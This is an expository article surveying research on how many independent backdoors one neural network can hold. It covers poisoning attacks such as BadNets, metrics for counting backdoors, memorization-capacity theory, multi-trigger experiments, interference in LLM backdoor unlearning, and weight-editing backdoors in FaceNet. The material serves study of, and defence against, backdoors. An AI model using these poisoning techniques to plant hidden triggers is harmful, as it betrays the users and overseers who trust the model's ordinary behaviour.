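# How many independent backdoors a single neural network can hold

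## What a backdoor is and how backdoors are counted

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. A backdoor is a link, learned in training, between a trigger and a behaviour that the network does not otherwise show. The trigger is the pattern, phrase or other input that activates the backdoor. The target is the label, response or other behaviour that whoever planted the backdoor wants the trigger to produce. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might identify every sign correctly except stop signs with a yellow sticker, which it labels as speed-limit signs.

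Most backdoor research comes from computer security and studies one backdoor at a time. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers put many triggers with different targets into one network and record what stops working as the number grows. How many backdoors a network can hold matters to people who study hidden policies, which are ways of choosing actions that a model follows only in some circumstances, because backdoors are hidden behaviours that an experimenter can plant deliberately and count. If one network can hold a great many of them without its ordinary performance getting worse, then good ordinary performance is weak evidence about what else the network contains.

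### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces backdoor poisoning to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a customer who pays an outsider to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's architecture, holds back some labelled images, and accepts the trained network if it is accurate enough on them. None of these images contains a trigger, so the test cannot reveal a backdoor.

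Gu and colleagues first tried this on small pictures of handwritten digits. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on a copy of each, gives the copies the label of the target, and adds them to the training set. Each such copy is a poisoned example. The attacker then retrains the network on the mixture. Training pushes the parameters towards whatever gets the labels right, and the one thing that sets the poisoned examples apart is the trigger. (In a harder variant, the clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change any labels and has to work through the images alone. It typically takes more poisoned examples, according to NIST.)

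One of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. Gu and colleagues tried all ninety ways of turning one digit into a different one. The networks failed to output the target digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their error on ordinary images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor. Another network was trained to classify every triggered digit as the next one up. It erred on 0.56% of triggered images and 0.48% of ordinary ones, while the network without a backdoor erred on 0.50% of ordinary images.

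The customer has fixed the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger pixel. The same parameters must perform the original task and detect the trigger, and *BadNets* showed that they can. Some of the small pattern detectors in the network's first layer had become trigger detectors.

The better-known experiment used US traffic signs and three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The network classified stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time. In the journal version of *BadNets* (2019), Gu, Liu and colleagues add that the attack worked for every sticker pattern they tried. They used a separate network for each sticker, so *BadNets* showed that a network can hold a backdoor but did not establish how many it can hold at once.

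### From two measurements to a count

Experimenters usually report two numbers for a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without triggers; for language models, they report scores on ordinary benchmarks instead. Success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses the same two measures.

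The choice of test inputs affects the success rate. The formula in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since classifying a triggered cat image as "cat" is no evidence of a backdoor aimed at cats. With ten equally common classes, including those inputs would give a backdoor that has no effect a success rate of around 10%. Even without them, ordinary errors keep the rate above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) found that a classifier trained on correct labels mistook triggered trucks for deer 0.1% of the time and triggered dogs for cats 6.1% of the time. Such errors matter a good deal if a 10% success rate is enough to count as a backdoor, but hardly at all if the threshold is 90%.

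Neither number is yet a count. To get one, train the same architecture with no backdoors and with k of them. Write A(0) and A(k) for the two clean accuracies, and S(i) for the success rate of backdoor number i. Choose a tolerance ε for lost accuracy and a threshold τ for success. The saturation point is then the largest k for which

A(0) − A(k) ≤ ε, and S(i) > τ for every i from 1 to k.

Whoever counts the backdoors has to choose ε and τ, and that choice can determine the count. In *BadNets*, a traffic-sign network with no backdoor had a clean accuracy of 90.0%. Three networks with one backdoor each scored 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). All three pass with a tolerance of three percentage points, but the bomb network fails with a tolerance of one. It would be odd to conclude from this that a network can hold the flower backdoor but not the bomb backdoor. Some of the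 spread is presumably chance variation between training runs, which a tolerance has to allow for. Overall accuracy can also hide a larger loss on one class of sign. The bomb network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, about four times the drop in its overall accuracy.

Averages do more damage on the success side, which is why the definition asks for every backdoor to pass. Take two imaginary networks with ten backdoors each and a threshold of 80%:

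| | Backdoors 1 to 9 | Backdoor 10 | Average success | Lowest success | Backdoors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% each | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Network B | 100% each | 0% | 90% | 0% | 9 |

Both networks have the same average, but one of network B's backdoors effectively does not exist. Li, He and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* when they trained ten triggers together into image classifiers. With targets drawn at random, the average success rate was 86.4%. Eight of the triggers were above 88%, but the other two were at 52% and 42%. The paper reports a rate for each trigger, so the failures are visible, although each rate is itself an average over four network architectures.

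Other experiments report only a pooled success rate, which can hide a weak backdoor. If k backdoors get equal shares of the test and their average success rate is m, the weakest could have a rate as low as 1 − k(1 − m), or zero if that is negative. As k grows, the average has to be very close to 100% to guarantee anything about the weakest backdoor. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, put up to fifty triggers into one classifier and tested them all together. One network with fifty triggers had a pooled rate of 99.88%, which guarantees at least 94% for each trigger. A different network, with forty triggers, had a pooled rate of 95.55%, which is compatible with one trigger that never works and another that mostly fails.

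### Triggers, targets and rules

Suppose a classifier responds to twelve triggers, four of which lead to "stop", four to "yield" and four to "speed limit". If a backdoor is a link between a trigger and a behaviour, the classifier has twelve. Hou and colleagues, whose networks follow this design, instead count one backdoor per target class, which any of several triggers can open, so by their usage it has three. Both usages work, but "twelve" or "three" alone is ambiguous, so a count of backdoors should state both the number of trigger-target links and the number of targets. Each trigger must also work on its own. Hou and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier attack that works only when all of its patterns are present at once, in which case a dozen patterns make up one trigger.

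Having many triggers for one target helps an attacker, because a defender has to find and disable all of them. It is an easy test of capacity, though, because the network may need only a loose rule such as "anything odd in the picture means stop". Giving each target its own trigger is a harder test, because the network must also tell the triggers apart. *FFCBA* (2025) describes a clean-label attack of this type and lists as one requirement that the triggers for different classes differ enough from each other.

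An attacker can also generate new triggers instead of using a fixed list. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) divided the image into regions, assigned each region to a target label, and placed a small patch of new random pixel values somewhere in the region each time. In a more elaborate version, a second network uses a target label and random noise to generate a trigger for that label, which works in any permitted position. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used all ten classes as targets. The attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 92%, against 92.4% for a network without backdoors.

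A network trained with the region scheme learns ten associations between a place and a label. An astronomically large number of patches would work, but they should not be counted as separate backdoors, because patches in the same place always have the same target, whatever they look like. Similarly, the digit-shifting network in *BadNets* produces ten different outputs in response to one pixel, but they all follow a single rule, "add one", so anyone who has seen a triggered 3 come out as a 4 can predict the other outputs.

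### Two senses of "independent"

The shifting network does not allow a free choice of target. Backdoors are independent in this sense if training would still have worked with any other pairing of triggers with targets. Twelve triggers and three targets allow 3 to the power of 12, or 531,441, pairings, and no experiment tries them all. If training works with a pairing drawn at random, that is reasonable evidence that it would have worked with the others too, but if the pairing follows a pattern, the network may have learned only the pattern.

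"Independent" also has a causal sense, in which backdoors are independent if none affects another. Trigger 5 should not set off trigger 6's behaviour, and installing or removing one backdoor should not change the others. Li and colleagues found failures of this kind when they added triggers one after another. The success rate of a one-pixel trigger fell from 92% to 41% after the next trigger was added, and to 2% after the one after that.

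Backdoors that can be chosen freely may still not be causally independent. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained language models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, two produced a fixed sentence, and two forced upper or lower case. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the others. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the case backdoors. Removing the backdoor that prints "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one nearly unchanged. Further training on ordinary text had no such effect, so simple forgetting does not explain the suppression. Bouger and colleagues attribute it to overlap in the internal changes that different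 removals make.

Eight high success rates alone would not have revealed this. Success rates measured one trigger at a time can support a claim of free choice, but showing causal independence requires experiments that add a backdoor, remove one, or test each trigger against the other backdoors' targets. Few counts come with such experiments. Without them, a large count shows only how many trigger-target links work, and some of those links may share most of their mechanism.

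### Why a count stops growing

As an experimenter adds backdoors, clean accuracy may fall by more than the tolerance. Or clean accuracy may hold up while some backdoors drop below the success threshold, because they overwrite one another or because the network cannot distinguish their triggers. Either result can be a sign that the network is close to the most backdoors it can hold.

A backdoor can also fail because it has too few poisoned examples, which looks much like a lack of capacity. Li and colleagues trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using ten triggers that shared one target. When each trigger had 1% of the images, or 500, the average success rate was 98.5%. When each had 0.02%, or ten images, average success fell to 33%, while clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 96%. The same architectures had held all ten backdoors with 500 images each, so a lack of capacity can't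 explain the drop. With ten images each, the strongest trigger still worked 90% of the time and the weakest less than 2%.

An experimenter who keeps the total amount of poison fixed while adding triggers will unintentionally create this shortage. With 5,000 poisoned images, going from ten triggers to 500 cuts the number of examples per trigger from 500 to ten. Success then declines as k rises, just as it would in a full network, and only a second run with more examples per trigger can separate the two explanations. A bigger network may not help. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples a language model needs is nearly constant across model sizes. Adding poison can also reduce accuracy. In the digit experiments of *BadNets*, error on ordinary images rose with the poisoned share of the training set, so an experimenter who adds more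 poison may push the loss of accuracy past the tolerance.

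## Why a network has room for backdoors: memorization capacity

A classifier can contain backdoors and still have good clean accuracy because ordinary inputs determine only part of its behavior. Two classifiers can give the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs on triggered ones, and an attacker who poisons the training set in effect chooses between them.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) builds a theory on this observation. Its main quantity, memorization capacity, is the number of extra sets of inputs that a learner can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

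### The attacker's goal

The setting has two classes, +1 and −1. Ordinary inputs come from a probability distribution D, and a true classifier h gives every input its correct label. The learner chooses from a fixed collection of classifiers, H, such as all those a certain architecture can express. It picks a member of H with as few errors on the training set as possible, a rule called empirical risk minimization. H contains h, so the learner can reach zero errors on any clean training set.

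Manoj and Blum represent a trigger by a patch function, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger on it. The trigger may be visible, but it must not change the true class h(x), so h(patch(x)) = h(x) for all ordinary inputs x, except perhaps a set of probability zero. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. Without this condition, an attacker could paint a speed limit over the stop sign and count the network's "speed limit" label as an error, even though it would be correct.

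The attacker knows D and h, and chooses a target t, a patch function and a number m. The poisoned examples are m random inputs from the other class, each with the trigger added and the label t. The attack succeeds if two things hold:

- Some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples together without a single error.
- However many clean examples there are, the learner's classifier has a success rate of at least 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker sets α and δ in advance.

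As usual, the success rate covers only inputs from the other class. Clean accuracy needs no separate condition, because a classifier that fits all of a large enough clean training set will also do well on new ordinary inputs.

### Labelling extra sets at will

Take k non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, no two of which overlap. The learner can memorize them on top of h if, for every list of labels b₁, ..., bₖ (each +1 or −1), H contains a classifier g such that

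g(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ and every i from 1 to k, and

Pr[g(x) = h(x)] = 1 when x comes from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. There are 2^k ways to label the k sets, and for each labeling H must contain a classifier that produces those labels and still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. This is the same free choice of targets that makes backdoors independent, with no loss of clean accuracy allowed. To apply the definition to backdoors, Manoj and Blum consider only sets that a trigger can produce, each made by applying an allowed patch function to all ordinary inputs of one class. The capacity therefore depends on the data and the permitted triggers as well as the model.

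If the memorization capacity is at least one, a successful attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. The poisoned share can therefore be arbitrarily small in a large enough training set.

If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed. Manoj and Blum want attacks that work at every error level, however low, so the triggered inputs must have probability zero under D. If they made up 1% of ordinary data, a classifier that got nearly all of them wrong would have an ordinary error of nearly 1%, and more clean data would not reduce it. On the triggered inputs, h gives the true label and the backdoored classifier gives the target, while the two agree on ordinary data. The set of triggered inputs can therefore take either label, which makes the capacity at least one. A capacity of at least one is thus both necessary and sufficient for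 a backdoor.

A theorem in the paper's appendix extends the sufficiency result to many backdoors. If the capacity is at least k, then for any list of k targets there are k patch functions that the attacker can use at the same time, each with its own batch of poisoned examples.

The necessary half of the result does not extend to several triggers in the same way. With one trigger, the clean and backdoored classifiers provide both of the labellings that the definition requires. With ten triggers, the definition requires 1,024 labellings and these two classifiers provide only two, so ten working backdoors do not prove that the capacity is ten.

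### The VC dimension as a ceiling

Memorization capacity can't exceed the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, an older measure of flexibility. The VC dimension of H is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three. They can produce all eight labelings of three points that are not in a row, but they can't produce all sixteen labelings of any four points.

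A learner cannot memorize more sets than its VC dimension. If it can memorize k sets, it can label those sets in every possible way. It can therefore label k points, one from each set, in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least k.

The VC dimension does not depend on the data, whereas memorization capacity counts only the capacity left over once the classifier gets ordinary inputs right. The two can be equal. In Manoj and Blum's extreme example, the ordinary data consist of a single point, the origin, and classifying it correctly uses up no capacity.

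The VC dimension also enters the number of poisoned examples. For k simultaneous backdoors, a number of the order of

(VC(H) + log(k/δ)) / α

is enough for each trigger. The number of backdoors appears only inside a logarithm. Going from one backdoor to a thousand adds about 7 to the bracket, which is next to nothing if the VC dimension is in the thousands. The total amount of poison still grows at least in proportion to k, because every trigger needs its own batch.

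In later work, the VC dimension also determines whether a defender can detect a backdoor when it is triggered. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must then alter a function so that its output changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender predicts the function's output on the suspicious input from its outputs on other inputs, and checks whether the prediction is right. The more flexible the class of functions, the less the other outputs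 reveal about this one, which is also why a flexible class has room for backdoors.

### A model with room for exactly two

Linear classifiers show where the room comes from. A linear classifier gives each coordinate of the input a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates, and outputs the sign of the total. Manoj and Blum prove that if inputs have d coordinates but the ordinary data lie in a subspace of only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. (They also assume that the data are bounded and keep some distance from the boundary between the classes.)

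Take d = 3 and s = 1. The clean inputs are the points (z, 0, 0) with z between −1 and 1, excluding z = 0, and the true class is the sign of z. Trigger A adds 2 to the second coordinate, and trigger B adds 2 to the third. Neither trigger changes the first coordinate, so the true class stays the same.

A classifier with weights (1, a, b) computes a total of z on a clean input, so its clean accuracy is 100% for any a and b. With trigger A, the total is z + 2a. If a = 1, the total lies between 1 and 3, and the output is always +1. If a = −1, it lies between −3 and −1, and the output is always −1. Trigger B works the same way through b, so the attacker can choose the target for each trigger independently.

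Now let trigger C do both things at once and add 2 to the second and third coordinates. Its total is z + 2a + 2b, which contains no weight of its own:

| Weight a | Weight b | Output with A | Output with B | Output with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | sign of z (no effect) |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

When A and B have different targets, the attacker can give C either target by making one weight outweigh the other. When A and B have the same target, C must have that target too. Suppose the target is +1. For A and B to produce +1 even at z = −1, 2a and 2b must each be greater than 1. The total for C is then always greater than −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so C also gives +1. We can fix the first weight at 1 because it must be positive for the clean inputs to be classified correctly, and rescaling all the weights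 changes no output. Of the eight ways to assign targets to A, B and C, six are possible.

No choice of a third trigger would help. If the attacker could label three sets at will, linear classifiers could label four points, one from each set plus a clean point, in all sixteen ways. Eight of these labellings get the clean point right, and reversing every weight gives the other eight. But the VC dimension of these classifiers is three, so they can't do this for any four points, and the capacity is exactly two. The ordinary task uses one of the three dimensions, which leaves two for backdoors.

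An experimenter who trained A, B and C with the target +1 would still measure a 100% success rate for each. Even with random targets, the experiment would succeed three times out of four, and the experimenter would then miss the constraint.

### Finding a free direction

The linear result implies that if inputs have 10,000 coordinates and the ordinary data occupy 100 dimensions, at least 9,900 backdoors fit. The attacker does not have to know which directions are free, because in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular small subspace. With these numbers, only about a tenth of a random trigger's length would lie within the subspace of the data.

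Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with high probability once d is large enough compared with s and the margin, the distance that clean points keep from the boundary. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), keeps the definition of memorization capacity and improves this result. For a fixed margin and failure probability, d needs to be only a constant multiple of s, whereas the 2021 result required a constant multiple of s log s.

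Small triggers require large weights. If trigger A added 0.1 instead of 2, the weight a would have to exceed 10 to make the classifier output +1 on every triggered input. A learner that accepts any weights could still fit the training set, but one that limits their size might find that no permitted classifier fits. Manoj and Blum prove a result of this kind for triggers no longer than the margin. With enough poisoned examples, the learner can no longer fit the whole training set, and that failure is a sign that someone has tampered with the data.

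### When there is no room

The simplest case of zero capacity is a collection H whose only member is a classifier that outputs +1 for everything, since no input can then receive a second label. Capacity is also zero for a linear classifier when the clean data fill a solid region on both sides of the boundary. Suppose the clean inputs in the example filled a cube around the origin, with the class still given by the sign of the first coordinate. Setting a = 1 would then misclassify the clean input (0.1, −0.5, 0), whose total is −0.4, along with a wedge of inputs around it. Any tilt of the boundary reduces clean accuracy, so there is no room for a backdoor.

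Spanning all the dimensions is not enough for data to have this effect. For example, the clean points (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) in one class and (−1, −0.1) and (−1, 0.1) in the other span the plane, so d − s = 0. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both classify all four points correctly and disagree about the point (0, 1). The gap between the classes lets the boundary tilt enough for one backdoor. This is why d − s is only a lower bound in the linear theorem.

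Classifiers more flexible than a linear one can have backdoors even when the data cover the whole input space. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and classifiers that may switch between the classes a limited number of times. If the true classifier switches once and the learner may use seven switches, six are left over. Changing the label of one isolated point takes two switches, one just before it and one just after. The attacker can therefore choose the labels of three points, and clean accuracy does not change because a single point has probability zero.

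### Why the theorem gives no number for a deep network

Real networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so it does not imply that a network with millions of parameters has millions of free directions.

The definition covers only two classes, so each trigger has two possible targets. In a ten-class network, k backdoors are independent only if all 10^k assignments of targets to triggers are possible. The theory also assumes that H contains a perfect classifier and that the learner fits the training data exactly. Actual networks make errors on ordinary inputs, and training may never find a particular classifier even if H contains it. Manoj and Blum work out the capacity only for simple collections of classifiers like the ones above.

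The guarantees about new inputs are also a difficulty, because they rest on the classical argument that a classifier from a collection with a small VC dimension must do well on new examples if it fits enough old ones. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that such arguments do not explain why neural networks generalize when they discuss whether their results on detecting backdoors carry over to deep learning. Their proof for k simultaneous attacks relies on the same kind of argument.

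For a network with a VC dimension in the millions, the formula would require millions of poisoned examples per trigger, but 500 images per trigger were enough for Li and colleagues to put ten triggers with a shared target into image classifiers. The theory explains why a network has room for backdoors and what uses up that room, but finding out how many it can hold requires adding backdoors until the network saturates.

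### Narrower networks are harder to backdoor

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) brings the linear argument closer to real networks by considering a single layer, which multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of weights. The attacker wants to change the matrix so that the layer's output stays the same for every clean training example but shifts for the poisoned ones by enough to make the later layers produce the target. Such a change exists if no example's activations are a weighted sum of the other examples' activations, and if some small alteration of each poisoned input would already fool the original network. The first condition requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, which is hard to meet with 50,000 training images, and the construction protects only the clean examples in the training set. The result still gives a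 reason to expect that width helps the attacker.

Wang and colleagues also tested this expectation in federated learning, where many users train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controls one or a few of the users. The triggers were unusual but natural inputs. The attacker wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck", and a model that sorts tweets into positive and negative to label positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as "negative". Like Manoj and Blum's extra sets, these inputs hardly ever appear in ordinary data, though their probability is not exactly zero.

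For the image task, Wang and colleagues compared a version of the network with half-width layers to a wider version, and the backdoor was easier to insert in the wider one. For the tweets, they tested models with internal vectors of size 25, 50, 100 and 200. The attacker could insert the backdoor easily at 100 and above, but it became progressively harder at smaller sizes. The smaller models also did worse on their main task, so shrinking a model to keep backdoors out also lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

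The trend is consistent with backdoors using capacity that the ordinary task leaves unused, but federated learning allows another explanation. Honest users keep training the model on clean data between attacks, which can gradually erase a backdoor, and a small model may lose it faster. Each model also had only one backdoor to learn, so the experiments test how easily a network learns one backdoor, and they don't show how many a network of a given width could hold.

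## Installing a few separate backdoors in one image model

One way to test whether backdoors compete for capacity is to put several different types into one network and compare each with the same backdoor in a network of its own. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) does this with up to seven backdoors. The paper considers networks trained on images from the web, where several independent attackers may each have poisoned a few images.

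### Seven attacks on one dataset

The seven triggers for CIFAR-10 come from earlier papers. Two are small marks, a checkerboard patch and a single pixel, each in a corner of the image. Two are faint patterns blended over the whole image, one of random noise and one of regular dimples. Another adds peaks to the image's frequency spectrum. The last two, faint stripes and a computed trigger called Narcissus, come from clean-label attacks. Narcissus appears in only 25 of the 50,000 training images. About 8% of the training images were poisoned, each with a single trigger. For a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, Alex and colleagues left out Narcissus and used the other six.

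Success rates and clean accuracy, in percent, were as follows:

| | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, seven together | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.9 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Single pixel | 67.1 | 35.0 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Blended noise | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Blended dimples | 99.9 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stripes | 18.9 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 49.4 |
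| Narcissus | 75.6 | 99.9 | – | – |
| Frequency peaks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.9 (average) | 91.8 | 97.6 (average) | 97.1 |

Clean accuracy barely changed. The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly understates the loss, because the network with only Narcissus had an unusually low clean accuracy of 87.6%, which pulls down the average for single attacks. Without that network, the average is 92.6%, and the seven attacks together lower accuracy by about 0.85 points.

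With a success threshold of 80%, five of the seven backdoors pass on CIFAR-10 and five of the six pass on traffic signs. The backdoors that fail when installed together also fail when installed alone, so their failure isn't evidence of crowding. The same is true on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training pictures, but only barely, because the stripes backdoor reached 79% alone, just below the threshold, and 57% alongside four other attacks.

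A backdoor can also work better when it is installed with others. On traffic signs, the single pixel did nothing as the only trigger in the training set but worked 93% of the time when five other triggers were included. Alex and colleagues report the effect without isolating its cause. The patch also sits in a corner, so training on it may have produced corner detectors that the pixel could use. On CIFAR-10, though, the pixel's success rate fell by about half when other triggers were included. Its rate on that dataset is unstable anyway, ranging from 42% to 71% in networks retrained after various defences had failed to remove it.

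Alex and colleagues drew each target at random and allowed repeats. With seven draws from ten classes, the chance that all seven differ is only 6%, so some of the CIFAR-10 triggers very probably shared a target. Shared targets are unlikely in their largest experiment, which used ImageNet, because five random draws from its 1,000 classes include a repeat only about 1% of the time. In that experiment, a ResNet-18 learned five backdoors from poisoned examples that made up 0.28% of 1.2 million images. Four had success rates between 91% and 99%, and the stripes reached 68%. The blended dimples needed only about 240 poisoned images to reach 92%. Alex and colleagues deliberately trained the network for a short time, and its clean accuracy was 58%.

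Backdoors are also harder to detect when a model has several. Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign any picture to a given class, and flags a class if its change is unusually small compared with the median. On traffic signs, it cut the average success rate of single attacks to 10%, but the rate stayed at 89% when six attacks were installed together. Alex and colleagues explain that when many classes have backdoors, the median is also low, so no class stands out. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than traffic signs, where at most six of the 43 classes had a backdoor and the median class had none.

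### Ten triggers, two of them nearly alike

Li and colleagues used up to ten triggers in their 2024 experiments. The triggers were a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, a slightly perturbed copy of that checkerboard, an optimised patch called Trojan, a blended-in pattern, stripes, a smooth pattern, a photo filter, a slight warping of the picture, and a trigger called Dynamic that differs from image to image. In the parallel version, each trigger had its own 500 training images from CIFAR-10, and the network trained on all of them at once.

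When all ten triggers shared one target, which is the easy case, a single ResNet-18 held them about as well as ten separate networks held one each. Average attack success was 97.95% in the single network and 97.96% in the separate ones, and clean accuracy was 92.9% compared with an average of 93.1%.

The two triggers that did badly with random targets were the checkerboard and its perturbed copy, and they did badly in all four architectures:

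| Success rate (%) | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 43.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Perturbed copy | 47.7 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 37.5 |
| Sum | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns such as these. The sums point to something more specific. If a network cannot tell two triggers apart and they have different targets, it can only give one target or the other, so the two success rates should add up to about 100%. They nearly do. (The percentages fit a test of about ninety images per trigger, so a few points either way mean little.)

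More poisoned examples barely helped the checkerboard and its perturbed copy. Going from 50 to 500 images per trigger raised the success rate of the photo filter from 53% to 96% and of the warping from 49% to 97%, but the checkerboard stayed at 52% or 53% and its copy rose only from 39% to 42%. Li and colleagues also report results for five triggers, without the perturbed copy, on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Again with random targets, the checkerboard worked 84% of the time in a ResNet-50 and 99% of the time in a vision transformer. The failure on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the two triggers interfering with each other, and it is weak evidence about how many backdoors the network could hold.

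A third labelling scheme was harder to learn than random targets. Every trigger shifted the picture's label to the next class, as in the digit-shifting backdoor of *BadNets*. Although all ten triggers followed this one rule, average success was 88%, and the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell to 90.7%. To apply the rule, the network has to recognise what is in the picture as well as detect the trigger, and only about 50 of a trigger's 500 images show any given class. With 50 images per trigger, success was 38%, compared with 66% for random targets and 83% for a shared target. The difficulty of installing a backdoor therefore depends on the behaviour it produces, which a count of triggers doesn't capture.

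### Adding triggers one after another

In the sequential version, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with one trigger for ten passes through the data, then added the next trigger's poisoned examples and trained for ten more passes, repeating this for each trigger. This imitates several people fine-tuning the same model in turn.

Almost every trigger's success rate fell as later triggers were added, an effect Li and colleagues call overwriting. The next two triggers nearly eliminated the one-pixel trigger, yet it kept a 94.5% success rate when trained in parallel with nine others in the same architecture. The network therefore had enough capacity for the backdoor, but later training erased it.

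Forgetting from lack of continued training may not fully explain why the network lost the one-pixel backdoor. The paper's formula for the successive training sets keeps the earlier poisoned examples, so if the experiment followed that formula, the network was still being trained on one-pixel examples when it lost the backdoor.

Some backdoors weakened and then recovered when the model was trained on a later trigger. The checkerboard worked 100% of the time after its own stage and after the next two triggers, Trojan and the blended pattern. Its success rate then fell to 56% after the perturbed checkerboard and 45% after the smooth pattern, returned to 100% after Dynamic, and dropped to 39% after the photo filter. Li and colleagues use the term cross-activation when training on one trigger makes another one work. Training on Trojan made the Dynamic trigger work 94% of the time, and training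 on Dynamic made Trojan work 79% of the time. Cross-activation on that scale is possible only between triggers with the same target.

Li and colleagues offer three conjectures that they have not yet tested. Conspicuous triggers may dominate training, so that the model learns faint ones less well. Similar triggers may use the same internal features. Traces of a suppressed backdoor may also remain in the weights until a similar pattern reactivates them. The checkerboard's return fits the last two conjectures.

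### Ten backdoors made by editing weights

A backdoor installed without training can avoid being overwritten. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, put ten backdoors into FaceNet, a face-recognition network, by changing only its last weight matrix. FaceNet turns each photo into a vector of 512 numbers, and two photos count as the same person if the angle between their vectors is below a threshold. Each backdoor's trigger is a particular celebrity's face, with no added sticker or pattern, and its target output is "different people" for any two photos of that celebrity.

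The attacker averages the vectors of some photos of the celebrity to get a direction x, then multiplies the last matrix by a projection that deletes everything along x. The celebrity's vectors all pointed roughly along x, so only the small differences between photos remain, and those point in many different directions. Other people's vectors have very little along x, so the projection barely changes them.

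The effect on angles is easiest to see by treating x as a north pole. Take two vectors of length one at the same latitude φ. The deletion changes the angle between them according to

1 − cos(angle after) = (1 − cos(angle before)) / cos²φ.

For an unrelated face, cos²φ is on average 511/512, so the angle between two photos hardly changes. For the celebrity, the latitude φ is large. If φ is 60 degrees, cos²φ is 1/4, and two photos that were 30 degrees apart end up 62 degrees apart.

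Zehavi and colleagues chose the ten people with the most photos in their collection. When each backdoor was installed alone, success rates ranged from 97.02% to 98.31%. With all ten in one network, the rates ranged from 96.39% to 97.81%, and no backdoor lost more than 1.01 percentage points. These figures are averages over 100 repetitions. Attackers edit the network one at a time, and each can treat it as clean. After the earlier edits, the network's outputs have no component along the directions already deleted. Each new direction is therefore perpendicular to the old ones, and deleting it leaves the earlier deletions intact.

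Clean accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, so errors rose from 65 to 113 per 10,000 pairs of photos. This 0.48-point drop is larger than the sum of the drops that the ten backdoors cause separately, which is 0.28 points. Zehavi and colleagues expect such a loss because deleting ten directions also deletes every combination of them, which makes any other face that lies close to one of those combinations harder to recognise.

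The method can install at most 512 backdoors, because each one uses up one of the 512 dimensions. Accuracy would become too low well before that limit, because ordinary faces in FaceNet are spread over the same space as the celebrities' faces, and each has a small component in every direction. In Manoj and Blum's linear example, the triggers lay along directions that ordinary inputs leave empty, so the backdoors did not reduce accuracy.

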